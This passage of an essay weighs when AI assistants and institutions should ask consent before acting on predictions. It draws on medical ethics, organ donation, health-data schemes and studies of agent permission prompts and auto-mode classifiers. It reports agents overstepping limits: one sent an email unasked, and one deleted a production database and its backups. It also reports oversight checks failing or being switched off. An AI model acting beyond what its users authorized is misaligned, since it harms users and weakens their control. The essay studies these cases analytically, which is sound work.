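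Respondents were to assume that the bookseller's predictions were right, although some may not have believed it. The drop from 41% to 29% suggests that some people object to not being asked. But the two percentages are hard to compare, because one question was about what respondents would do themselves and the other was about a practice applied to everybody. Most people also rejected the bookseller's programme even when they could choose whether to join. In a smaller, informal survey of university students, 69% approved of automatic purchases of household goods without consent. None of these questions measured whether people would trust the seller less afterwards, and the argument depends on that.

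### The nurse on the night shift

Eyal's first challenge is an imaginary case in which a patient has refused a drug that would probably help her. While she sleeps at night, a nurse could add it to her drip without leaving a trace, and nobody outside the medical team would know. Public trust would probably not suffer, so the trust-promotion argument gives the nurse no reason to hold back. Yet most people think that consent matters just as much at night as during the day.

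One answer is that no law could allow treatment "late at night only", because patients would hear of it and stop trusting hospitals, and a secret law would be unacceptable. Eyal replies that this justifies only having the law, while the ordinary duty of consent is about what the nurse should do. (Whether a rule's general benefits give anyone a reason to follow it when it does no good is a wider problem for consequentialists.)

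Eyal also reports a reply from the bioethicist Dan Wikler. Secret treatments will occasionally be discovered, however unlikely discovery seemed. Because it had seemed so unlikely, people will then suspect that doctors do the same thing everywhere, and trust could collapse. Eyal answers that if this were always true, a perfectly rational egoist who valued other people's trust would never cheat them, even with good reason to expect to get away with it, which is clearly false. Sometimes the chance of discovery and the likely damage are small enough to make cheating worthwhile, and the same is true for doctors who secretly do their patients good.

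If the drug's benefit is B, the chance of discovery is p and the harm from discovery is L, the nurse does more good than harm when B is greater than p × L. Wikler argues that L grows as p shrinks. Suppose the drug is worth one healthy week and the chance of discovery is one in 1,000. For Wikler to be right, discovery has to cause at least 1,000 lost weeks. This is possible if a newspaper story keeps 1,000 people away from their doctors and each loses a week. If the chance is one in ten million, discovery has to cause at least ten million lost weeks. It is hard to believe that one nurse's act could do that, so Eyal seems right that Wikler's reply sometimes fails.

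An institution that acts on predictions instead of asking is likely to be found out, because it does so thousands of times and usually keeps records. If each act has a one-in-1,000 chance of coming to light, the chance that at least one of 5,000 does is over 99%. The benefits also add up, so the policy may be worthwhile even if discovery is nearly certain. But when the predictions are right, the main benefit of not asking is the time saved. A policy that saves each of a million users ten minutes is worth having only if its discovery does them, on average, less than ten minutes' worth of harm each. Discovery could easily do more harm than that if it led even a few of them to hide symptoms from their doctors.

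### Weighing trust against other goods

More trust is not always better. Many defenders of informed consent say that patients used to trust doctors too much, and Eyal thinks that some people now trust them too much and others too little. He adds that distrust would have to bring medical systems close to collapse to outweigh the good that doctors forgo by respecting refusals, and he finds little evidence that it would.

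Eyal also imagines doctors who respect consent only for the sake of public trust. Their patient needs treatment now and mistakenly refuses it. By accepting her refusal, they leave a particular sick person untreated to protect unidentified future patients. He points out that this conflicts with the common belief that rescuing someone in immediate danger comes first. A strict consequentialist may not share that belief, but must still count what the patient loses.

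Both challenges are about refusals, and they are much weaker when the institution correctly expects the patient to say yes. Unless delay is dangerous, asking her then takes a little time but doesn't deprive her of treatment. So the trust argument may work better for predicted consent than for the cases Eyal discusses. But asking also protects less trust in these cases, since people are presumably less upset to hear that a doctor did what the patient wanted without asking.

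Consent procedures can lower trust. A doctor who says "Don't trust me: you decide!" invites scrutiny, which may reassure the patient, but she also implies that doctors need watching. If she discloses that she will profit from an experimental operation, people may remember the profit long after they forget that she volunteered the information. In interviews about medical research, some African American participants said that consent forms existed to protect hospitals, and one believed that signing meant losing all legal rights. Eyal thinks researchers will have to find out whether consent raises or lowers trust overall. A plain question such as "Shall I send this?" seems less likely to cause suspicion than a form or a disclosure.

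Small breaches may do no damage. Bok feared that deceptive psychology experiments would make their subjects distrust health professionals too. Eyal doubts it, because most of the subjects are psychology students, who seem to use medical services as much as anyone else. He accepts the view that people trust someone to do a particular thing, so a student who was fooled in a laboratory may expect tricks from the next experimenter and still trust her doctor.

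Tännsjö replied as a hedonistic utilitarian, someone who judges acts only by the pleasure and suffering they cause. He maintains that his view supports roughly the consent rules that Western medicine already has and does not conflict with common sense. In many cases, he argues, doctors should let people refuse treatment simply because people presumably know best what is good for them. This makes the case for asking less dependent on trust. But an accurate predictor also knows what the patient would say, so when the answer can be predicted, the case for asking depends more on trust again.

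In *Trust but verify* (2014), Bok agrees with Eyal that trust cannot justify consent rules by itself. She also warns that calling trust necessary invites abuse, and she thinks patients have good reason to be sceptical of health systems with well-documented failings. Eyal, by contrast, holds that even irrational trust can do good by helping people cooperate. Bok's position gives patients a different reason to want to be asked, since being asked lets them check what the doctor is about to do, whether or not they trust him.

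### Organ donation in Brazil

Brazil adopted presumed consent for organ donation in a law that President Fernando Henrique Cardoso signed on 4 February 1997, according to the Brazilian magazine ComCiência. According to *Organ Procurement* (2000), the law took effect in January 1998 and made every adult a donor unless they had registered a refusal. Doctors could remove organs without telling the family. In São Paulo, 75% of residents said in 1995 that they were willing to be donors, but only 63% did in 1997, during the debate over the law. People rushed to register refusals, and the government abandoned presumed consent in October 1998.

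Willingness fell before any hospital could use the law, so wrong guesses about dead patients can't explain the drop. The drop also made the presumption less accurate. A rule that treated every São Paulo resident as willing would have been right about 75% of them in 1995 and about 63% two years later.

But Brazilians had other reasons for distrust. In 1997 newspapers reported that a man had woken in a field with his eyes surgically removed. That July, a woman learned that she was missing a kidney, which a São Paulo hospital had apparently taken nine years earlier. Doctors' organizations opposed the law, and the president of the Federal Council of Medicine said that millions of illiterate people could not afford to miss a day's work to register a refusal. The two polls can't separate the effect of the law from the effect of these fears.

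*Trends in organ- and tissue-specific donation refusals in São Paulo, Brazil* reports that doctors kept asking families for permission. Few families can therefore have experienced the law as written, and any harm it did probably came from the announcement that doctors no longer had to ask. *Nudging to donate organs* says only that people believed the change had made mistrust worse.

Other countries don't show a clear pattern. *Organ Procurement* reports that, among countries that presumed consent, Austria obtained kidneys from dead donors at twice the rate of most European countries, but Greece and Italy had lower transplant rates than countries with voluntary donation. Spain introduced presumed consent in 1979, but its donation rate began to rise only ten years later, and Spanish experts credit other policies, including efforts to build public trust. Asking doesn't guarantee donations either.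 Brazilian doctors now need the family's permission, and *From diagnosis to refusal* reports that 46% of families interviewed in 2024 refused.

### Medical records in England

England's care.data programme was meant to copy patients' records from their family doctors to a central database, for research and for planning health services. Patients could opt out, but nobody asked them to opt in. In January 2014 the National Health Service sent households a leaflet that explained the benefits but not the risks and included no opt-out form. According to *Media content analysis of general practitioners’ reactions to care.data*, only 23% of 1,400 people surveyed remembered receiving the leaflet, and 45% did not understand the scheme. In another survey, 80% of 600 family doctors felt they didn't know enough about the scheme.

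Over a million people opted out of England's care.data programme within a few weeks, according to *Covid-19*, which attributes the public anger to the prospect of private companies using personal details. The health service suspended the programme in February 2014 and closed it in July 2016. *The care.data consensus?*, an analysis of Twitter posts, found that users saw opting out as a way to declare their lack of trust.

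Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015) argue in *The social licence for research* that the programme had legal authority but lacked a "social licence", meaning public acceptance that goes beyond obeying the law. They report that people who join medical studies rarely rely on the details of consent forms, which matter more as signs that the study is legitimate. This fits Eyal's suggestion that asking works partly as a ritual. Patients who know that others will see their records may also confide less in their doctors, as the trust-promotion argument predicts.

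It is unclear how much of the damage came from not asking. Carter and colleagues also mention unclear rules about who would see the data and doubts about whether the programme served the public good. *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society* cites an analysis that identified mismanaged publicity as one of the main causes. England didn't try asking each patient first, so nobody knows whether that would have kept more people's trust or collected enough records to be useful. It also didn't try a version in which people understood the scheme and could easily refuse. Later data schemes in 2021 and 2023 met similar distrust, according to *Challenges in understanding inequities in help-seeking for possible cancer symptoms*, and more than 5% of patients have now opted out of sharing their data for research.

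### Agents that act unasked

Researchers have also begun to study trust in AI agents that act without asking. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student first. The students rated each task on scales from 1 to 5.

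| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Most of the students thought the email itself was adequate or good, but all 20 named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the task. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret". Even a student who had told the agent to send the email once it was written felt this regret, explaining that they might have wanted to add or remove something. That reason has more to do with catching errors than with trust.

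The study had no comparison group whose agent asked before sending, so the lower trust could have other explanations. The email task had the lowest success rating, and an email to a professor is more embarrassing to get wrong than a schedule. The students distrusted the agent only with the email, which supports Eyal's view that people trust someone to do a particular thing. When the agent saved a schedule to a file without mentioning it, eight students were surprised, and Pochampally and colleagues conclude that the discomfort came from the agent's failure to tell them. Notifying them would probably have been enough in that case.

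In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (May 2026) tested a tool called ConLeash with 16 people. It checks an agent's actions against limits the user has approved, and asks the user when an action would go beyond them. After the participants had used it, the researchers described a case in which ConLeash would ask the user about an action that an "auto mode" would approve. In auto mode, a language model decides whether an action is safe enough to go ahead. All 16 sided with ConLeash. One said the model applied generic safety standards, while ConLeash followed rules the participant had set for their own data.

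The participants considered only one imagined conflict, just after a session with ConLeash on a video call moderated by one of its developers. ConLeash was also the more cautious of the two in that conflict, so their answers don't show whether they preferred their own rules to a model's judgment or just preferred to be asked. To tell these apart, the researchers would also have needed a case in which the user's rules allowed an action and the model wanted to ask. Fourteen of the 16 said they would use auto mode, but only for low-stakes tasks, so they didn't distrust it completely.

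Their distrust may also have been reasonable. When Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions, auto mode approved 285 of the 291 actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, because it looks for dangerous actions and does not track what the user has allowed. The paper also cites an agent that deleted a company's production database and its backups without asking. After incidents like these, people may distrust actions taken without permission because they expect harm, and that distrust might fade if agents proved reliable.

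Participants chose "always allow" in 13.3% of decisions with ordinary prompts, which offer permission for a tool as a whole, and in 46.3% with ConLeash, which offers permission within stated limits. They also felt more confident with ConLeash that the agent would stay within what they had intended, giving a median rating of 5 out of 5, compared with 3 for ordinary prompts. People seem willing to let an agent act without asking more often when they can see the limits of its permission.

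### Telling people and letting them refuse

An institution might keep people's trust without asking, by telling them what it does and letting them refuse. Eyal suggests something close to this when he argues that patients don't need to know every relevant fact if they can easily get a full account and start an audit that could lead to severe penalties, because doctors who know this have good reason to behave. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly cared about whether they could undo an AI agent's action and work out afterwards what had happened.

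This would deal with much of the fear and the doubts about honesty. A person who knows she can say no has little reason to avoid the institution, and an institution that reports what it did is not deceiving her. It would do less about resentment. The colleague who would gladly have lent his book would probably still mind if the borrower took it and left a note. But nobody has shown that resentment over correct guesses spreads far enough to make people avoid an institution, so resentment is a weak basis for a general rule.

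However, people need a real chance to refuse, and neither Brazil nor England gave them one. Brazilians had to register with a government agency that many of them didn't trust. In England, most people in the survey didn't remember the leaflet. When people ignore notices, asking may be the only way to be sure they know they can refuse. Asking is also safer when a later refusal would be useless.

The trust argument therefore supports asking before acts that people can't undo and regard as theirs to decide, such as sending a message in their name or sharing their medical records. For most other acts, it supports only a clear notice and an easy way to refuse. It rarely requires asking each time, since a standing permission with clear limits also shows that the institution asked. The woman's assistant could ask once whether it may book her trains, send her a weekly list of bookings, and still ask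 before emailing anyone on her behalf.

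## What constant asking costs

If the assistant asked about all 1,000 decisions, it would take the woman's time, interrupt her, and make her decide things she would rather leave to someone else. After enough questions, she would probably stop reading them. This inattention is the strongest objection to constant asking. An unread "yes" catches no errors, gives no practice in deciding, and counts as confirmation of a prediction that may be wrong. It may support trust for a while, because people can feel in control without reading the questions, but that trust is unlikely to last once something goes wrong and the institution points out that they agreed to it.

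### Time, interruption and questions that wait

One minute per question may be too high an estimate for a simple prompt and too low for an interruption that breaks concentration. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that answering a request every few seconds cancels out the time an agent is supposed to save. Another said that reading each request before answering was exhausting.

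A question also delays other questions, which the 5% rule leaves out. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a person who oversees several agents at once. Each agent lacks one piece of information. In each period, it can search existing records, work on parts of the task that don't need the missing information, or send the person a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Every unfinished task loses points each period, and urgent tasks lose more. The model also deducts points for searching, sending a question and answering one.

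In one of their examples, the person is always available. Task A loses 4 points per period, and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the information with one search. Task B loses 1 point per period, and its agent has a 10% chance. Task C loses half a point per period, and only the person can supply what it needs. The table shows the expected total loss for each question she could answer first.

| Tasks waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first |
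|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 |

With only tasks A and B, she should answer A first because it is urgent. If task C is added, she should answer B first, even though A and B haven't changed, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime and leave her free for C. Wang and colleagues prove that no score calculated from each task alone can always put the right question first.

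Wang and colleagues also calculate the expected extra loss from this delay, which they call the pairwise price of shared attention. When two tasks have no other work left and both need her answer, one has to wait. The expected extra loss is the smaller of the two tasks' losses per period, divided by the chance that she is available. If the tasks lose 4 points and 1 point per period, and she is available half the time, the expected extra loss is 2 points. Wang and colleagues tested a policy that adds up these extra losses on 864 invented sets of three or four tasks. On average it came within 0.07% of the best possible result, and its losses were 18% to 31% lower than under three common rules for when to ask. A policy that ignored the extra losses tended to ask too often. The 5% rule also ignores them, so an assistant that competes with others for the woman's attention should use a higher threshold.

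Asking more often is sometimes better, however. An agent with other work to do may do better to ask sooner, because the answer may arrive while it is working. In another of their examples, an agent with nothing else to do searches first and needs the person to answer half the time. If the agent also has another task, its best policy is to ask at once, keep searching if she is busy, and withdraw the question if the search succeeds. Under that policy, she answers 75% of the time.

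The person in this model always answers correctly, no matter how many questions she has already been asked. The model therefore accounts for delay and effort but not fatigue.

### Decisions people would rather not make

Some questions are unpleasant to answer even when they take no time. Sunstein (2017), in *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism*, lists reasons people choose not to choose. They may lack expertise or fear making a mistake. The subject may be painful, such as organ donation or the care of someone who is dying. They may not want the responsibility, or the regret if the choice turns out badly. Having to choose makes a person responsible for the result, and Sunstein counts this as a loss of welfare in itself.

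The burden of deciding can reverse the advice to ask about invitations. Suppose one invitation comes from someone the woman has fallen out with, and having to decide would spoil an hour of her evening. Asking is then worthwhile only if the chance of error is above 60 in 500, or 12%, rather than one in 500. The true chance is 10%, so the assistant would do better to decline without asking, if it knew how she would feel. She may also be a poor judge of how often she should be asked. Sunstein cites research in which people underestimated how long choosing would take and overestimated how much they would gain from it.

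Sunstein's *Active Choosing or Default Rules?* (2014) reduces the choice between asking and setting a default to a comparison of decision costs and error costs. If a subject is complex and unfamiliar, choosing takes effort and people often choose badly, so a default is better. Asking is better if people understand the subject, their situations differ, and policymakers don't know enough to set accurate defaults. The 5% rule makes the same comparison for a single decision. A good personal predictor weakens this case for asking, because differences between people matter less when it can account for them.

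### When requiring an answer beats a default

The best-known evidence for making people answer comes from pensions. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) studied a large US financial company that gave new employees 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join its 401(k), a workplace retirement savings plan. Only about 5% failed to return it. In November 1997 the company switched to a telephone system, and anyone who didn't call stayed out of the plan.

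Three months after being hired, 69% of the employees who received the form were in the plan, compared with 41% of those hired a year later under the telephone system. The 28-point gap shrank to 17 points after two years and 5 points after three and a half, so the form mostly brought forward a decision many people would have made anyway. The form doesn't seem to have made employees careless, since they chose savings rates close to those that similar employees under the telephone system had reached after 30 months.

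Reminding people may not have the same effect. At another company, 1,503 employees who were not in the plan received a survey asking when they intended to join. Of the 123 who replied, 3.3% joined in the next four months, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't reply.

Carroll and colleagues also built a model to work out when a compulsory choice is best. Each employee has a best savings rate, s, and starts at the default rate, d. Changing it takes an effort that varies from month to month. Until she changes it, she loses L each month, where κ is a constant:

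L = κ × (s − d)²

She acts only in a month when the effort falls below some cutoff. If P is the chance of such a month and c̄ is the average effort in those months, her expected total loss, φ, satisfies:

φ = P × c̄ + (1 − P) × (L + φ)

If she has to choose at once, her loss is just the average effort over all months.

As an invented example, suppose that choosing a new rate takes an employee between 15 and 105 minutes, depending on the month, and that she loses the equivalent of 11 minutes for each month she stays at the wrong rate. If she counts later losses in full, she waits for a month when the job takes less than an hour, which happens half the time. The job then takes her 37.5 minutes on average, after an average delay of one month, so she loses about 49 minutes in all. If she had to choose at once, she would lose 60 on average. A procrastinator who counts later losses at about 41%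 of their real size waits for a month when the job takes less than 33 minutes, which happens one month in five. She spends an average of 24 minutes on it after an average delay of four months, and loses about 69 minutes in all, so a compulsory choice would have been better for her.

Propositions 2 and 3 of the paper generalize this. If people procrastinate badly enough, compulsory choice is always best. If they procrastinate moderately, compulsory choice is best only when their needs differ widely, and a default in the middle is better when their needs are similar. If they hardly procrastinate, some default is best. These results assume that employees know what suits them better than the planner does. Carroll and colleagues think this is true of how much to save but not of which funds to buy, so they prefer a default for the choice of funds.

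The model also applies to a planner who can partly predict each employee's best rate. The remaining uncertainty has the same role as differences between people, so the case for compulsory choice weakens as the predictor becomes more accurate. Employees also received the company's form only once, with other paperwork, when they started the job. The result supports asking an important question that people would otherwise put off, which is very different from asking 1,000 small ones. It does give a reason to ask beforehand about some invitations, because the woman may see a declined invitation in her weekly summary, mean to reverse it, and put off doing so until the event has passed.

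### From reading to clicking

Habituation is the decline in people's attention to a repeated request, until they approve it without reading it. Most of the evidence that people habituate to requests from AI agents comes from programmers, who receive the most requests.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accepted 93% of its permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. High approval does not show that people have stopped reading the prompts. If the woman read all 1,000 of her assistant's questions carefully, she would also approve 97% of them, because that is how often it is right. Claude Code users do reject 39% of the plans it shows them, but a plan is also more likely than a single command to need changes.

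A more informative test is whether people notice a bad request. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce that decline, but most testers didn't refuse even early on, so repetition within a session can explain only part of the failure. Some may have already been in the habit of approving prompts. Others may not have cared because the code wasn't theirs, and people working on their own projects might do better.

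*Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default, with more than one answer allowed. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since people may not notice or admit it. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain more privileges. These people seem to save their attention for requests that look risky, which works only if the risky ones look different from the rest. The study also recommends that systems avoid treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. A predictor trained on those approvals would learn from a person's fatigue as well as her preferences.

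Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents wrote for public software projects. Reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on particular lines fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

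The agents' code may have improved, however, and Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the code more would still have checked it as closely, so the drop in comments points to habituation. But better code would also draw fewer comments, because reviewers would find fewer faults in it. Reviewers approved only 42.4% of submissions even in the last tenth of their reviews. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, perhaps because reviewers had longer queues, as in the model of shared attention.

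### Consent banners

Most people know habituation from the website banners that ask them to accept tracking. Consent is the most common of the six legal grounds on which EU law lets companies process personal data. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit et al., 2026) cites research showing that such interfaces condition people to agree without deliberating, and that many are designed to steer people towards agreeing. Reading the banners carefully would not solve the problem, because many harms appear only after companies have combined data from many sources.

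Laws often require companies to collect only the data they need. Kochar and colleagues argue that routine click-to-consent overrides this requirement, because a company can collect more once a visitor has clicked. If so, the consent banner takes up the visitor's time and removes a protection she would otherwise have had.

Kochar and colleagues favour a preference that a person sets once and her browser sends to every site. An earlier signal of this kind, Do Not Track, failed because no law required sites to obey it. Through its successor, Global Privacy Control, visitors can tell sites not to sell or share their data. California gives the signal legal force and requires every browser to include it from 2027, and the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut have brought cases to enforce it. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus package, proposed in November 2025, would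 let people set their cookie preferences in the browser and make sites wait at least six months after a refusal before asking again.

A signal like this is a standing refusal. It is clumsy, since it applies equally to sites the person trusts and sites she doesn't, but she only has to think about it once.

### Rules that lead back to questions

Standing rules reduce the number of questions only if people are willing to decide things in advance. Ting Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (August 2026). The 113 participants, none in the software industry, supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond the tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Each person worked under one of the three arrangements described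 earlier. Those who wrote their own rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
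| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. All the private-data actions were unrequested, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking anything useful. But 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" for private data, and 17 of those 23 then let the assistant read private messages.

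The high approval rate partly reflects who was asked. People who strongly objected to a kind of action could choose "never" and were then not asked about it, which left the more relaxed people to answer. But this can't explain why the group let more through overall. Perhaps having written a rule already made people feel protected, though Yan says the experiment cannot identify the reason. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from the group that approved everything remained significant, but the difference from the model-reviewed group did not.

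In the experiment, even a few fresh questions protected people less than one might expect. Participants who were asked about everything still approved two in five of the unrequested actions. This isn't evidence of habituation, since the group with the most prompts also blocked the most, and two minutes is too short for much fatigue to set in. Some of the approvals were probably not mistakes. Almost everyone agreed to a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and they may well have been glad of it. The participants' own earlier answers are a better standard for judging which approvals were mistakes. In 56 cases, participants were asked about an action they had said beforehand the assistant should never take, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. They either changed their minds or weren't paying attention.

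Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, even though one design blocked far fewer unrequested actions. An institution that evaluated its permission system by asking users how much control they felt would have missed this difference.

Yan suggests narrower rules based on people's answers. If someone keeps approving messages to the same person, the system could offer to allow those without asking, but still ask about new recipients. For reversible actions, the system could start a short countdown and then act unless the person stops it. Both ideas fit the woman's assistant, which could ask her once whether to stop checking about the 9:10 train.

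### Handing the approvals to a model

People who tire of prompts also find ways to stop them. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had turned off all permission checks at some point or told the agent not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. If an agent doesn't ask fewer questions, then, people often stop the questions altogether by giving it the broadest standing permission they can.

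Anthropic's answer is auto mode, in which a second model blocks the agent's risky actions. It became the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend the mode to most Claude apps. When an action is blocked, the agent tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system resumes asking for approval. The second model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. These included 800 that testers had approved, and testers refused only six that the model had allowed.

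The checking model looks for evidence that the user authorized the action, rather than predicting whether she would say yes. It is instructed to treat anything the agent decided on its own as unauthorized until she says otherwise. It reads her messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the model missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognized the danger but mistaken something the user said for consent. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

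The gap was much larger in the sessions that Li and colleagues replayed, where an auto mode approved nearly every action that users had not authorized. So such a model seems far better than a bored person at stopping dangerous commands, but poor at keeping an agent within the limits its user set. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Some users also change how they supervise. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, reporting on a study of millions of interactions, describes experienced users who let the agent work without approving each step but interrupt it more often when something looks unusual. They pay attention to the work as a whole instead of to each request. This suits a programmer who is watching the screen, but it would not help the woman with invitations she never sees.

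### A thousand answers against fifty

The running example has so far assumed that she catches every error she is asked about. If the assistant never asks, its 30 mistakes lose her 3,000 minutes a year, including 2,500 from the five events she would have wanted to attend. If it asks about everything, the total depends on how many of the mistakes she notices.

| Share of mistakes she catches | Minutes spent answering | Minutes lost to mistakes she misses | Total |
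|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 60%, about the rate in Yan's experiment | 1,000 | 1,200 | 2,200 |
| Half | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| 14%, about the rate among Anthropic's testers | 1,000 | 2,580 | 3,580 |

Asking only about the 50 invitations loses her 550 minutes. Always asking loses her more than that in every row, and if she catches fewer than a third of the mistakes, it loses her more than never asking.

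A person who approves without reading spends less than a minute on each question. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per prompt when they had to approve everything. At that speed, 1,000 answers take about 130 minutes, and if she still catches half the mistakes, the total is about 1,630 minutes. That is much less than the 2,500 minutes, but still nearly three times the 550.

Routine questions do most of their damage by making her less careful with important ones. Suppose she reads carefully when she gets 50 questions a year but catches only half the mistakes when she gets 1,000. The extra 950 questions take 950 minutes to answer and save her 250 by preventing half of the ordinary mistakes. But they also make her miss half of the five events, which loses her 1,250 minutes. That is about 1.3 minutes for each extra question, more than the minute it takes to answer.

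She may not read even 50 questions carefully, especially if they look like the prompts she gets from every other program. If she catches only half of the mistakes about invitations, asking only about invitations loses her 1,800 minutes, still 700 fewer than asking about everything. The assistant could reduce the loss by making these questions look different from ordinary prompts, or by saving them up and sending a few at a time when she isn't busy.

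## Whether benefits of the practice justify asking in each case

If the assistant asks the woman about all 50 invitations, it will have predicted 45 of her answers correctly. Those 45 questions take her 45 minutes a year and change nothing. The policy of asking is still well worth having, because the other five answers save her 2,500 minutes. But a critic can accept this and still see no reason to ask any particular one of the 45 questions.

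A user has declined a monthly sales breakfast eleven times, and yesterday she wrote to a colleague that she would never go again. When the next invitation arrives, her assistant correctly predicts that she will decline, but its maker requires it to ask about every invitation, so it takes a minute of her time. Suppose that she wouldn't mind if it declined without asking, and that nobody else would hear of it. The maker has plenty of other answers to check the model against, and she gains no useful practice from turning down one more breakfast. Asking her this time does no good, even though each of the four defences shows that a practice of asking does.

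Frey (1984), in *Utility and Rights*, describes the same weakness in the more serious case of killing. Classical utilitarians explain the wrongness of killing mainly by its effects on other people, so their reason against a particular killing depends on whether it has those effects. If it has none, the reason disappears, and if the effects are good on balance, they become a reason to kill. Critics take this as a sign that utilitarianism overlooks something about persons. The same result is easier to accept in the breakfast case.

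### The charge of rule worship

In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, J. J. C. Smart (1956) argued against following a good rule when breaking it would do more good. Suppose following a rule gives the best results 99% of the time. Smart agrees that people should rely on it when they are in a hurry or can't trust themselves to be impartial. But if they have worked out the consequences, trust the calculation and know that breaking the rule would be better this time, he calls obeying it "superstitious rule-worship".

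Smart argues again in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973) that someone who defends a rule because it makes people happier has no reason to follow it when it doesn't. He rejects the reply that everyone obeying the rule is better than no one obeying it, because some people could obey while others don't.

Smart illustrates the point with the nautical almanac, the tables sailors use to work out their position. He imagines an almanac that is right in 99% of cases and a long calculation that is always right. A sailor who did the calculation and got a different answer would be foolish to follow the almanac. But Smart adds that sailors who often make mistakes in the long calculation may do better to stick to the almanac.

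Suppose the almanac is wrong 1% of the time and a sailor's calculation is wrong 2% of the time, independently of the almanac. Then only the calculation is right in about 1% of cases (0.01 × 0.98), and only the almanac is right in about 2% (0.99 × 0.02). So when the two disagree, the almanac is right about twice as often as the calculation. The sailor should overrule the almanac only if the calculation is wrong less often than the almanac.

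Smart also distinguishes what we should do from what we should condemn. In one of his cases, a friend dying on a desert island makes him promise to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. Nobody else knows of the promise, and a hospital would do more good with the money. Smart thinks he ought to give it to the hospital, though he expects he would keep his promise. He also thinks that if people found out he had broken it, they would be right to condemn him, since condemning broken promises does good.

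A regulator could reason in the same way and fine the assistant's maker for skipping the breakfast question, even though skipping it was harmless. So an act consequentialist can support a law that requires asking, with penalties for breaking it. The penalties give the maker a reason to obey when it might get caught, but not when it won't, which is the problem Eyal's night nurse example exposed.

### Hare's two levels

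Hare agrees with Smart about what makes an act right, but his two-level view leaves most everyday decisions to simple principles that critical thinking has selected beforehand. In *Moral Thinking* he places real people between two imaginary extremes. The "archangel" knows everything relevant, thinks instantly and has no bias, so it can judge every case on its merits without simple principles. The "prole" has human weaknesses to an extreme degree and can only follow principles learned from others.

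The assistant is far from an archangel. It reported 99.9% confidence about the breakfast, but also about the five events she would have wanted to attend. If it may skip asking whenever it is sure, it will skip all 50 questions. A perfect set of exemptions could save her at most 45 minutes a year, while wrongly exempting one of the five events would lose her 500 minutes. Trying to exempt the other 45 questions is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of wrongly exempting one of the five is below about 9% a year.

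The answer in the breakfast case is known, as the critic will object, but only because the example stipulates it. An assistant has to act on the evidence it has. Hare can therefore admit that the breakfast question did no good and still hold that the maker was right to build an assistant that asks it. Similarly, a homeowner whose house never burns down didn't need her insurance, but she would have been right to cancel it only if she had known there would be no fire.

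Williams objected in later work that one person can't easily hold both of Hare's attitudes. If she knows that she is loyal to a principle only because it gets good results, she will find it hard to stay loyal when she calculates that breaking it would be better. An assistant avoids this problem, because its designers can do the critical thinking at leisure and the program can apply the result without reassessing it.

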